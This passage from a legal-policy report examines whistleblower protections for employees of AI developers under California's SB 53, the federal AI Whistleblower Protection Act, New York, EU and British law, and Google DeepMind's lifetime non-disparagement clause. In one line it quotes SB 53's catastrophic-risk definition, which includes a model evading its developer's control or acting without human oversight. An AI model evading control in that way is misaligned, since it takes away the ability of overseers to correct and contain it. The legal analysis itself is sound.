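Other employees can still use the state's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which SB 53 preserves and which lets any employee report a suspected violation to a government agency. SB 53 also adds violations they can report. A large developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue) must comply with its own published safety plan, and no frontier developer may make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a large developer commits to four weeks of testing in its plan and managers allow only one, any engineer can report the breach, but she has no such right if the plan doesn't specify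 how long tests must last.

### More than 50 people or $1 billion

A covered employee who reports a danger that breaks no law needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety "resulting from a catastrophic risk". The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in share value doesn't count towards the $1 billion.

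The harm must come from a single incident in which a model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The single-incident rule excludes some large dangers. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model can help a novice make a toxin, and she expects ten attacks that would each kill or seriously injure about 20 people. The total would be about 200 victims, but no single incident would exceed 50. The list also probably excludes a model that guides a human hacker through an attack on a hospital, however many patients die, because the hacker is overseeing the attack.

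In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive whose concerns would also be hard to fit under this threshold. Sayidali and colleagues write that the company dismissed her within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and attributed it to sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. A product can harm many children one at a time without causing a "catastrophic" incident.

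The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, but she doesn't have to prove that a catastrophe would happen. She should therefore keep the law's protection if she makes an honest and competent mistake about a test result.

### Whom she may tell, and what she can win

A covered employee may take her concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. She may also use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. The list doesn't include journalists, members of the state legislature or outside experts.

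It also omits California's Office of Emergency Services, the agency to which SB 53 makes companies report serious incidents. An employee could easily assume that this was the right office to warn. But if the danger broke no law, neither section 1107.1 nor the state's general whistleblower law would cover her report there.

Large developers must also provide an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. An employee needs only a good-faith belief that her information indicates a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. The company must update her monthly on its investigation and any actions it has taken in response, so it needs a way to reply to anonymous reporters. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those whom a report accuses.

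This is less than the signatories of the Right to Warn letter requested, because the report stays inside the company. The monthly update is still useful, since OpenAI's January 2026 policy on raising concerns set no deadline for replying to a safety concern.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If she shows that her report contributed to the company's action against her, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway, for legitimate reasons. A court can award her legal fees and can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues. Before deciding whether to issue that order, the judge must consider how much the company's conduct might frighten other covered employees. An appeal doesn't suspend the order.

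SB 53 sets no fine of its own for signing an unlawful contract. Its civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply to failures in companies' safety plans, statements and incident reports. The law also does not address arbitration. California could have done little to restrict arbitration clauses, because the Federal Arbitration Act generally overrides state laws that single them out.

### The late amendments and the first year

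The Assembly amended SB 53 on 5 September 2025, according to the Legislature's floor analysis. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September. According to the Assembly's committee analysis, recent amendments had gone into print so late that some advocates may not have had time to update their positions.

In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) was also critical, but credited the law with giving employees a secure channel, protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell staff about their rights. A company must display a notice of these rights at work or send one to each covered employee every year.

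The advocacy groups Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. The enacted text includes a general response to the critics in its findings, which call for "targeted interventions" that balance AI's benefits against its risks. This could justify limiting the law to companies that train the most powerful models. It is a weaker reason for protecting only some of their employees, since covering an extra engineer would burden a company very little unless it wanted to punish her.

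Outsiders can't yet tell how often employees have used the law. Their reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, and the attorney general does not have to start publishing anonymised totals until 1 January 2027. As of early December 2026, no lawsuit under the new sections appears to have become public.

### The Senate bill's lower threshold

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced S. 1792, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. One of the Democrats, Chris Coons, said he had long been concerned that technology companies know much more than regulators, researchers and the public about the risks of their products (Office of Senator Coons, 2025).

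The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect reports of an "AI violation", which includes breaches of federal law connected with AI. The term also includes "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of victims, so a toxin that might harm 20 people in an attack could qualify. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the think tank LawAI, calls the lack of protection for warnings about dangers that break no law the most important gap in California's general whistleblower law, and the bill's definition would fill that gap.

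Employees are separately protected when they report any security lapse that could let someone acquire a state-of-the-art AI system by theft or other means. LawAI notes that this covers the theft of algorithmic secrets as well as models. Aschenbrenner's 2023 security memo to OpenAI's board would probably have qualified.

S. 1792 covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. They may report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, any member or committee of Congress, or someone inside the company with power to act. Like California's law, the bill does not include journalists among the recipients it lists.

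The federal bill would bar any agreement or condition of employment from waiving its "rights and remedies". A confidentiality agreement therefore couldn't take away the right to report, and an arbitration clause couldn't keep a whistleblower from seeking relief at the Department of Labor or in court. LawAI had warned that companies could otherwise neutralise whistleblower laws through the agreements they make employees sign.

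The bill's arbitration term seems designed for claims that the whistleblower brings. The bill doesn't clearly stop a company from starting arbitration to enforce its own contract, as Meta did against Sarah Wynn-Williams. An employee whose report was protected could argue that the arbitration was retaliation. Wynn-Williams could not have made that argument about her book, because she had addressed it to the public.

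Under the federal bill, a whistleblower would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. She would have up to six years to sue, but the bill borrows its complaint procedure from an aviation law that normally requires a complaint within 90 days. Someone who waited a year before seeing a lawyer might therefore be unable to sue.

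If she won, she would get her job back, double her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. How much "back pay" is worth depends on whether it includes equity. Take an employee on the OpenAI package that Business Insider reported, $300,000 in salary plus about $500,000 a year in units, who wins 18 months after her dismissal and earned nothing in between. On salary alone she would receive

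2 × 1.5 × $300,000 = $900,000.

If the units counted as pay too, she would receive 2 × 1.5 × $800,000 = $2.4 million.

### The defence-bill amendment and the House draft

Bill Sponsor's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* page lists no action on S. 1792 since the Senate referred it to a committee on the day it was introduced. The bill has a companion in the House of Representatives, H.R. 3460, and may find support in the Senate, where more than thirty members from both parties belong to a whistleblower protection caucus, according to OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*. But it competes for attention with the dozens of AI bills in the two chambers that Bullis (2026) counted in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

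In June 2026 Grassley and Coons tried to speed up passage by offering nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues think this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They credit the amendment with extending protection to contractors, although S. 1792 already covers independent contractors.

The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists a whistleblower amendment from the two senators, number 6115, which the Senate "ordered to lie on the table". That phrase means only that senators may take the amendment up later. The day's list includes more than 200 other amendments to the same bill, and senators never vote on most of them. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that Congress had adopted the amendment. If Congress doesn't pass S. 1792 before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the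 bill will lapse and the sponsors would have to introduce it again.

The House has a broader proposal, Representative Jay Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026). This discussion draft, dated 2 June 2026, includes a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. Sayidali and colleagues say it would also make confidentiality agreements unenforceable against whistleblowers and keep their claims out of forced arbitration, but they consider Grassley's bill the strongest proposal.

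The draft could also take protection away. For three years, it would override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, including the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Laws of general application would survive, so Californians could probably still use section 1102.5. But if SB 53's duties to publish and follow a safety plan disappeared, employees would have fewer legal violations to report. Whether employees would be better off overall depends on how much protection the federal section gives them.

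### Three gaps in the federal bills

Sayidali and colleagues support all three federal proposals but think they share three weaknesses.

The bills would let a whistleblower who has already spoken defeat a confidentiality agreement in court, but they would do nothing for a researcher who is still wondering whether the company would sue her for speaking. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress. The report found that sweeping NDAs discourage reports even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they are unenforceable. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to copy Rule 21F-17, the securities rule that makes imposing such an agreement a violation in itself. SB 53 already does part of this by forbidding companies to "enter into" these contracts, but it has no equivalent of the SEC to look for them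 and impose fines.

The bills also cover only people the company pays. AI companies rely on outside researchers to look for dangerous behaviour in their models, and many of these researchers are unpaid academics or volunteers. A company can punish such a researcher by suspending her account. Sayidali and colleagues accept that breaking the terms of service can justify a suspension, but worry that a company could use the same terms against someone who finds something inconvenient.

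Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that S. 1792 could leave evaluators contracted to test frontier models unprotected. The bill defines an "employer" as someone who pays the individual for work. If an AI company hires a testing firm, the firm pays the evaluator, so the AI company may not be her employer. Gitau and colleagues also warn that employees who report violations of state AI laws could go unprotected, because the bill's definition of a violation mentions only federal laws. To be protected, an employee who told a federal agency that her company had broken SB 53 would have to show that she was also reporting a substantial and specific danger.

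The last weakness of S. 1792 is that it doesn't mention equity, although OpenAI's departing staff feared losing units they had already earned. The bill forbids discrimination in the terms of "employment or post-employment", which a court might well apply to the cancellation of vested units. But Sayidali and colleagues point out that a court might dismiss the value of shares in a private company as speculative. They propose adding a sentence that names equity clawbacks as unlawful retaliation. That sentence should also mention tender offers, because a company can leave a critic's units untouched but refuse to let her sell them.

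### The case that the bills go too far

Opposition to SB 53 came from industry. The California State Assembly's analysis lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, and three other business groups as opposed unless the bill was amended. Anthropic supported the bill. SB 53 mostly regulates safety plans, so these positions are weak evidence of what each group thought of the whistleblower chapter.

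Employers have a stronger case against S. 1792 because it is broad. It has no threshold for computing power or revenue, so it would apply to a hospital that uses AI to read scans as well as to OpenAI. It protects reports of any federal violation "related to or committed during" the development or use of AI, which might include a breach of tax law that has nothing to do with the technology. Congress could remove that part without weakening the bill's protection for warnings about dangerous models.

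The phrase "failure to appropriately respond" is also open to dispute. If a company finds a danger, adds a safeguard and launches, an evaluator may reasonably but wrongly believe that the safeguard is inadequate, and the bill would protect her report. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI had similarly complained that the Right to Warn letter was too vague. But a loose definition does much less harm in the bill, because the report goes to officials, who can investigate and conclude that the company was right.

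Trade secrets are the most serious concern. OnLabor concludes that S. 1792 balances useful disclosures against companies' legitimate secrets better than SB 53 does, because it covers more people and more kinds of disclosure while still safeguarding employers' interests. However, SB 53 is more careful about how reports are handled, requiring California's attorney general to strongly consider the risk to trade secrets and security before passing a report on. S. 1792 has no such requirement, and it allows reports to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, who have constitutional immunity for what they say in debate. A company could reasonably ask that employees give technical details only to a committee or agency that can keep them confidential.

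Some managers will also worry that an employee who expects to be fired for poor work could file a report first to protect herself. She would still need a reasonable belief in what she reported. But the company would then have to meet a high standard of proof, and might pay her to leave even if firing her would be justified. Existing whistleblower laws create the same problem.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

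New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which both take effect on 1 January 2027, mainly require large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Neither is known for restricting employees' contracts as SB 53 does. Employees in New York already have a better general law, Section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which protects people who tell a supervisor or a public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It has covered former employees and independent contractors since 2022. Whistleblowers must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body.

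In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Each member state applies the directive through its own law. It protects current and former workers, contractors, volunteers and job applicants. Nobody can waive its protection in a contract, and a person who reasonably believes that a disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

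The directive covers only breaches of law, but these may include failures to deal with dangers that would be lawful in California. The AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", so a company that knows its model is dangerous and does too little about it may be breaking European law.

The directive can also protect someone who goes to the press after the authorities have failed to act. The whistleblower must usually give them three months to respond, or six in justified cases, unless the danger is imminent.

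### An evaluator's warning under each law

Suppose an evaluator works for a large AI company in San Francisco. Her tests convince her that a new model gives novices expert-level help with a toxin that could kill more than 50 people in one attack. Her managers consider the evidence, disagree, and launch the model. They have followed the company's safety plan and made no false statements about it, so they appear to have broken no law. She sends her results to California's attorney general. After seeing no action for two months, she gives them to a journalist.

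| Law | Her report to the attorney general | Her disclosure to the journalist |
|---|---|---|
| California's section 1102.5 | Unprotected, because she reports no violation | Unprotected |
| SB 53 | Protected | Unprotected |
| S. 1792, if Congress passed it | Probably protected | Unprotected |
| New York's section 740, if she worked there and told a public body | Protected, usually after she has raised the matter internally | Unprotected |
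| EU directive, if she worked there and told the competent authority | Protected if she reasonably believes the company breached the AI Act | Too early, unless the danger is imminent |

Her report to the attorney general would lose its protection under SB 53 if she were a contractor, or if she expected an attack to harm 20 people instead of more than 50. S. 1792 could still protect it in both cases, provided the AI company paid her directly. If she had left the company before making the report, S. 1792 would clearly cover her, but SB 53 might not.

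Talking to the journalist would also make it harder for her to win a retaliation claim over her earlier report. If the company fired her the following week, she could argue that it was punishing her for going to the attorney general, but the company could reply that it dismisses anyone who gives confidential test results to a newspaper. If it had done so before, it could probably meet even SB 53's high standard of proof. It could also sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement, since no American law in the table overrides that agreement for disclosures to the press.

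SB 53 and S. 1792 would not stop the company from enforcing a non-disparagement clause against her, even if she had told the journalist only that she thought the model was unsafe, without giving any results. For protection, she would have to rely on her employer's promises, such as the safety exception in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

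## Google DeepMind's lifetime clause in Britain

Some researchers at Google DeepMind in London have employment contracts that forbid them to criticise Google in public for the rest of their lives, The Washington Post reported on 3 November 2026. Google has told its British staff that it does not enforce the ban against people who have left. Its new contracts no longer extend the ban beyond employment, but it has not announced any change to the old ones. British law would override the clause for some warnings about danger, including some that an employee takes to a newspaper, but it gives little protection to someone who speaks out because they think a lawful military contract is wrong.

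### A promise made at hiring

The Post reviewed one contract and interviewed two current employees, who stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation, according to *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (International Business Times, 2026). Many of their colleagues had to sign the clause to get the job, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026).

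A recruit who signs a non-disparagement clause knows less about the company than OpenAI's departing staff did. She has not yet met her managers or seen how they treat a bad test result, and her promise also covers any policies the company adopts later, including ones that neither side expects when she signs. Sofia Liguori, the engineer whose resignation brought the clause to light, made that promise when she joined DeepMind in May 2023. At the time, Google's published principles ruled out using its AI for weapons and surveillance. Google removed that pledge in February 2025. In April 2026 it signed a contract letting the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose", including mission planning and weapons targeting, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026).

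A clause in a hiring contract is milder than OpenAI's exit agreement in one respect, because a recruit who dislikes it can take another job, and AI researchers have plenty of offers. OpenAI threatened to take away money that people had already earned, while no published account links DeepMind's clause to equity. But few people would turn down a job at DeepMind to preserve their right to make criticism they don't expect to make. The clause may also be harder to challenge in court than OpenAI's, because Google gave recruits something new, a job, in return for signing.

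Accounts of the clause's scope differ slightly. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) describes a ban on publicly criticising the company, while Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) describes a ban on sharing negative opinions about it. Liguori told Steinhorn that "criticism is not disparagement", and some of OpenAI's signatories read their own clause in a similar way. A judge might agree with her, but an employee who tested that reading would risk a lawsuit.

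Liguori also said she had done some research and found no other leading AI lab with such a restrictive clause. This may be true of current contracts, since OpenAI has dropped its standard clause and Anthropic promises an exception for safety, but outsiders cannot read most labs' contracts. OpenAI's old lifelong release was at least as strict.

### Sofia Liguori's resignation

Liguori worked on using AI to route electricity through the power grid more efficiently, on a team that looked for socially useful applications. While on maternity leave with her first child, she became troubled by Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli state. She told Breese she had known "nothing" about it when she joined. Google has said the deal is not aimed at secret or especially sensitive military work involving weapons or spying.

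She first objected internally. After returning to work in August 2025, she wrote to ask her immediate colleagues to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles in internal channels. She said the company deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a policy against "aggressive language". In April 2026, she and more than 600 colleagues petitioned Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject the Pentagon contract. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped working the day after Google announced the contract, using sick leave and holiday. She formally resigned on 20 October.

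Liguori had criticised Google under her own name while she still worked there. She told Bloomberg that the company had responded to workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust its leaders, and that "it's all left very broad", according to International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. After resigning, she told the BBC and other outlets about the military contracts and the clause that forbade her to discuss them. She told Breese that she had always been prepared to lose her job, but that "being sued by Google is different". In Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google's complicity'* (2026), she says the risk was worth taking and encourages others to test how far the real limits differ from those they imagine.

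No legal action against her had become public by early December 2026. Her experience is limited evidence of how Google would treat the next critic, because much of what she discussed was already in the news, and suing a new mother who had resigned on principle would have brought Google far more bad publicity than her interviews did. Google might respond differently to a less sympathetic critic, or to one who revealed an unpublished test result.

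Another DeepMind researcher resigned in October over military work, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). The resignations prompted British colleagues to check their own contracts, and many found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal platform. Some posted emojis alluding to George Orwell's *1984*, according to Jornal 24 Horas' *Funcionários do Google querem 'revelar a verdade sobre a IA'* (2026).

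People had to check, which suggests that some had forgotten the clause or never noticed it. If so, it cannot have kept them quiet before October. Others knew about it. On 21 October the researcher Andreas Kirsch wrote on X, in a post reproduced by Ette Media, that staff were "scared to speak out about AI safety" and military uses because of their contracts. The clause may also help explain why Google's signatories of the Pacing the Frontier letter in July withheld their names more often than those at OpenAI and Anthropic. This is weak evidence, since many of Google's signatories work outside Britain and may have different contracts.

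### Google's assurance and the old contracts

After the complaints began, a Google executive told British staff that the company does not apply the restriction to former employees, according to Radar Digital. Breese describes the assurance as a promise that Google will not enforce the clause against workers who criticise it after leaving. A spokesperson told the Post that Google had recently removed the post-employment ban from its hiring contracts. It is unclear whether Google did this before or after Liguori spoke out.

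| Person | What the contract forbids | What Google has said |
|---|---|---|
| Former employee | Criticism for life | It does not enforce the ban |
| Current employee on an old contract | Criticism now and after leaving | It will not enforce the ban once she leaves |
| New recruit | Apparently, criticism while employed | The ban ends when she leaves |

In 2024 the Right to Warn letter asked companies not to "enter into or enforce" agreements that forbid criticism about risk. Google's changes mostly meet that request for people who leave, but current DeepMind staff would have to resign before they could rely on the assurance.

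The employees want Google to delete the clause from existing contracts because, they argue, an executive's statement leaves them unsure what they may say. Under English law, a former employee who relied on the assurance would have a good defence if Google sued, much as OpenAI's former staff would have had after the May 2024 memo. But Google can usually withdraw the assurance for the future by giving reasonable notice. Someone who criticised the company in November 2026 is therefore fairly safe, but someone who plans to speak in 2030 can't be sure the assurance will still apply.

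As at OpenAI, a clause may deter people even if the company never enforces it. Wilkins quotes one DeepMind employee who told the Post that the purpose was "to basically intimidate people", even "if it's not enforceable". Another argued that the public "deserves to know" about the technology's potential harms and often learns of them only from insiders.

Google says staff can report concerns about safety and responsibility through internal channels, and that it has always encouraged open dialogue on those subjects. Such channels work better for reporting technical faults than for objecting to a policy the leadership has chosen. More than 600 people objected to Pichai about the Pentagon contract, and he disagreed with them. A company may reasonably expect its staff not to campaign publicly against a decision while it pays them to carry it out, but that doesn't justify restricting what they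 say after they leave.

Google would find it hard to defend keeping a term in old contracts that it has dropped from new ones. A short signed deed would be enough to release each person from the clause. Steinhorn reported on 1 December that the company was looking to amend the lifelong clauses retroactively, though she did not quote Google confirming this.

Google has not disclosed how many people the lifetime clause covers. The published accounts concern staff in Britain and don't show whether contracts elsewhere contain it. It is also unclear whether Google has told people who left years ago about the assurance. Nothing in the assurance's reported wording suggests that it relaxes their duty of confidentiality.

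### When British law overrides the clause

Section 43J of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* voids any term in an agreement between a worker and her employer "in so far as it purports to preclude" her from making a protected disclosure. This covers both confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses, whether signed at hiring, during employment or on departure. Protection can continue after a worker leaves. But the section voids only the part of a clause that would stop a protected disclosure, so the rest of DeepMind's ban could remain binding.

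To qualify, the worker must disclose information that she reasonably believes tends to show one of the following:

- a criminal offence;
- a breach of a legal obligation;
- a miscarriage of justice;
- danger to any individual's health or safety;
- damage to the environment;
- sexual harassment, which Parliament added with effect from April 2026;
- deliberate concealment of any of these.

She must also reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest, but she keeps her protection even if she turns out to be wrong. Because danger to health or safety is a separate category on the list, she does not have to show that anyone broke the law. California's general whistleblower law has no such category, and SB 53 covers lawful dangers only if they could be catastrophic.

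The act protects information better than opinions. In *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that a disclosure needs enough factual content to tend to show one of the matters the act lists. A nurse who says that nobody has cleaned the wards for two weeks has probably met that test, but one who says only that the hospital ignores health and safety has not. Under the same rule, an employee's statement that "Google neglects safety" would not be protected.

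Protection also depends on whom the worker tells. She can gain it most easily by telling her employer or a legal adviser. She can also tell a person or body that the government has designated for particular subjects, such as the Health and Safety Executive or a Member of Parliament, if she reasonably believes that her information is substantially true and within the recipient's remit.

The conditions for going to the press, in section 43G, are stricter. She must reasonably believe that what she says is substantially true, and she must not be acting for personal gain, so someone who sells her story or writes a memoir for money will probably fail. She must also meet at least one of these conditions:

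- she has already given substantially the same information to her employer or a designated official;
- she reasonably believes that her employer would punish her for doing so;
- no designated official covers the subject, and she reasonably believes that telling her employer would lead to someone hiding or destroying evidence.

Going to the press must also be reasonable in all the circumstances. A tribunal would consider how serious the danger is, whether it is continuing, what the company did about any earlier report and whether she followed its procedures. If the matter is "exceptionally serious", section 43H lets her go to the press without reporting it elsewhere first. Her decision must still be reasonable, and the tests on truth and personal gain still apply.

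### A safety warning and an objection to military work

Suppose an evaluator leaves DeepMind and tells a newspaper that Google launched a model after its own tests showed the model could help a novice make a deadly toxin. She had shown her managers the results and asked for a delay, which they refused. Her statement contains specific facts about a danger to people's health, so it very probably qualifies even if the launch was legal. Because she had already told her employer, she also meets one of the conditions for going to the press.

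Google could reply that it took her report seriously and added a safeguard before the launch. If a tribunal thought the safeguard adequate, it might find that going to a newspaper was unreasonable. Her case would also be much weaker if she published details that helped people make the toxin. But she has a real chance of protection, whereas an evaluator in San Francisco who gave the same results to a journalist would have none under the California laws.

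The act covers danger that has happened, is happening or is likely to happen, and the word "likely" could cause difficulty for employees who warn about improbable disasters. In *Kraus v Penna*, a case about legal obligations, the Employment Appeal Tribunal took "likely" to mean more probable than not. An employee who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% might seem to fall short of that standard. Her best answer is that the act refers to people being endangered, not harmed, and that somebody exposed to a 10% chance of death is already in danger.

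A different former employee tells the newspaper that "Google should not let the Pentagon use its AI to choose targets, even if the law allows it". This is a moral judgement about a lawful contract, and it contains little information and reveals no crime, breach or concealment. Section 43J would therefore probably not stop Google from enforcing the clause against her, and she would have to rely on Google's assurance.

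She could try to bring her objection within the act by adding facts. The category of danger to health or safety covers "any individual", whether the danger arises in Britain or abroad. Information that a targeting system often misidentifies civilians might well qualify. A tribunal is much less certain to treat a weapon's ordinary purpose as the kind of danger Parliament had in mind, since every employee of an arms manufacturer could then claim protection for describing its products.

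If she had evidence that a customer was using the system to commit war crimes, disclosing it could qualify as reporting a criminal offence, wherever the crimes took place. But a disclosure does not qualify if making it is itself a crime, which could exclude some classified details. Liguori has objected to military work on principle and has also accused Google of complicity in genocide. The law would treat those statements differently. The accusation would qualify only if she disclosed information that she reasonably believed tended to support it.

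Even the evaluator with the test results could not be certain of her legal position before she spoke. If Google sued, she would have to persuade a judge that her disclosure met every condition, and the loser in an English civil case usually pays a large part of the winner's legal costs.

### The government's plan to restrict NDAs

On 24 November 2026 the British government announced new limits on NDAs, to take effect in January 2027 (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister calls time on abusers hiding in plain sight*, 2026). Victims of crime will be free to speak to anyone, including the media, even if they have signed an NDA. Confidentiality clauses in new NDAs between workers and employers will also be void where they would silence someone who has experienced or witnessed harassment at work.

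Neither change would help the two former DeepMind employees, because one wants to discuss a dangerous model and the other a military contract. The announcement refers to new NDAs, so the workplace change might not even help a DeepMind researcher who wants to describe harassment in public if her only agreement is an employment contract from 2023. She might still have a claim under the whistleblowing rules.

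The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has promised to look for further gaps. Next year the government will set out how it plans to extend the harassment rules beyond the workplace to include freelancers, fans and others. It has announced nothing comparable for warnings about AI or for criticism of employers in general. Sarah Wynn-Williams asked ministers to release people who have already signed agreements. That would help DeepMind's staff only if the law also covered the subjects they want to discuss.

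Extending the ban to AI risk would take more careful drafting than the harassment rules did. A person describing harassment usually reveals little that a competitor or an attacker could use, while a researcher describing a dangerous model might reveal a lot. But Parliament could safely go further on non-disparagement clauses by making them void when someone criticises a company's safety record without disclosing confidential information. That would protect statements of opinion, which the 1996 act does not.

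### The union vote

DeepMind's London staff are also organizing through a union. The campaign began in February 2025, when Google's parent company, Alphabet, dropped the pledge on weapons, and it mainly aims to make Google withdraw from its military contracts. In May 2026, 98% of the Communication Workers Union's members at DeepMind who voted backed the campaign, Fortune (2026) reported. Only union members voted, so the result doesn't show how much support the union has across the office.

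Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily that month but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Staff felt after later meetings that the company was not taking them seriously. On 12 November the Communication Workers Union and Unite applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles union recognition disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report, quotes Google as saying it had "acted in good faith from the outset" and listened to both supporters and opponents of the union.

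The proposed union would represent roughly 1,000 employees by WIRED's count, or 1,200 by Steinhorn's. It would need a simple majority of the votes cast to win, though the organisers hope more than half of the office will vote.

A union victory would not oblige Google to negotiate over the lifetime clause. An employer legally compelled to recognise a union has to bargain only over pay, hours and holiday, and DeepMind's managers have already argued that staff cannot use the process to choose which contracts they work on. Google could agree to discuss more, and it has practical reasons to. The researchers are hard to replace, and employees told Steinhorn that the company worries a great deal about losing them.

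A union could also criticise Google on its members' behalf. John Chadfield, the Communication Workers Union's national officer for technology, told WIRED that managers had treated the staff's concerns as an "administrative box-ticking exercise". He could speak under his own name because he works for the union and has not signed DeepMind's contract. The two employees WIRED quoted stayed anonymous for fear of a backlash. Staff expect the ballot in the coming months, but it had not taken place by early December 2026.
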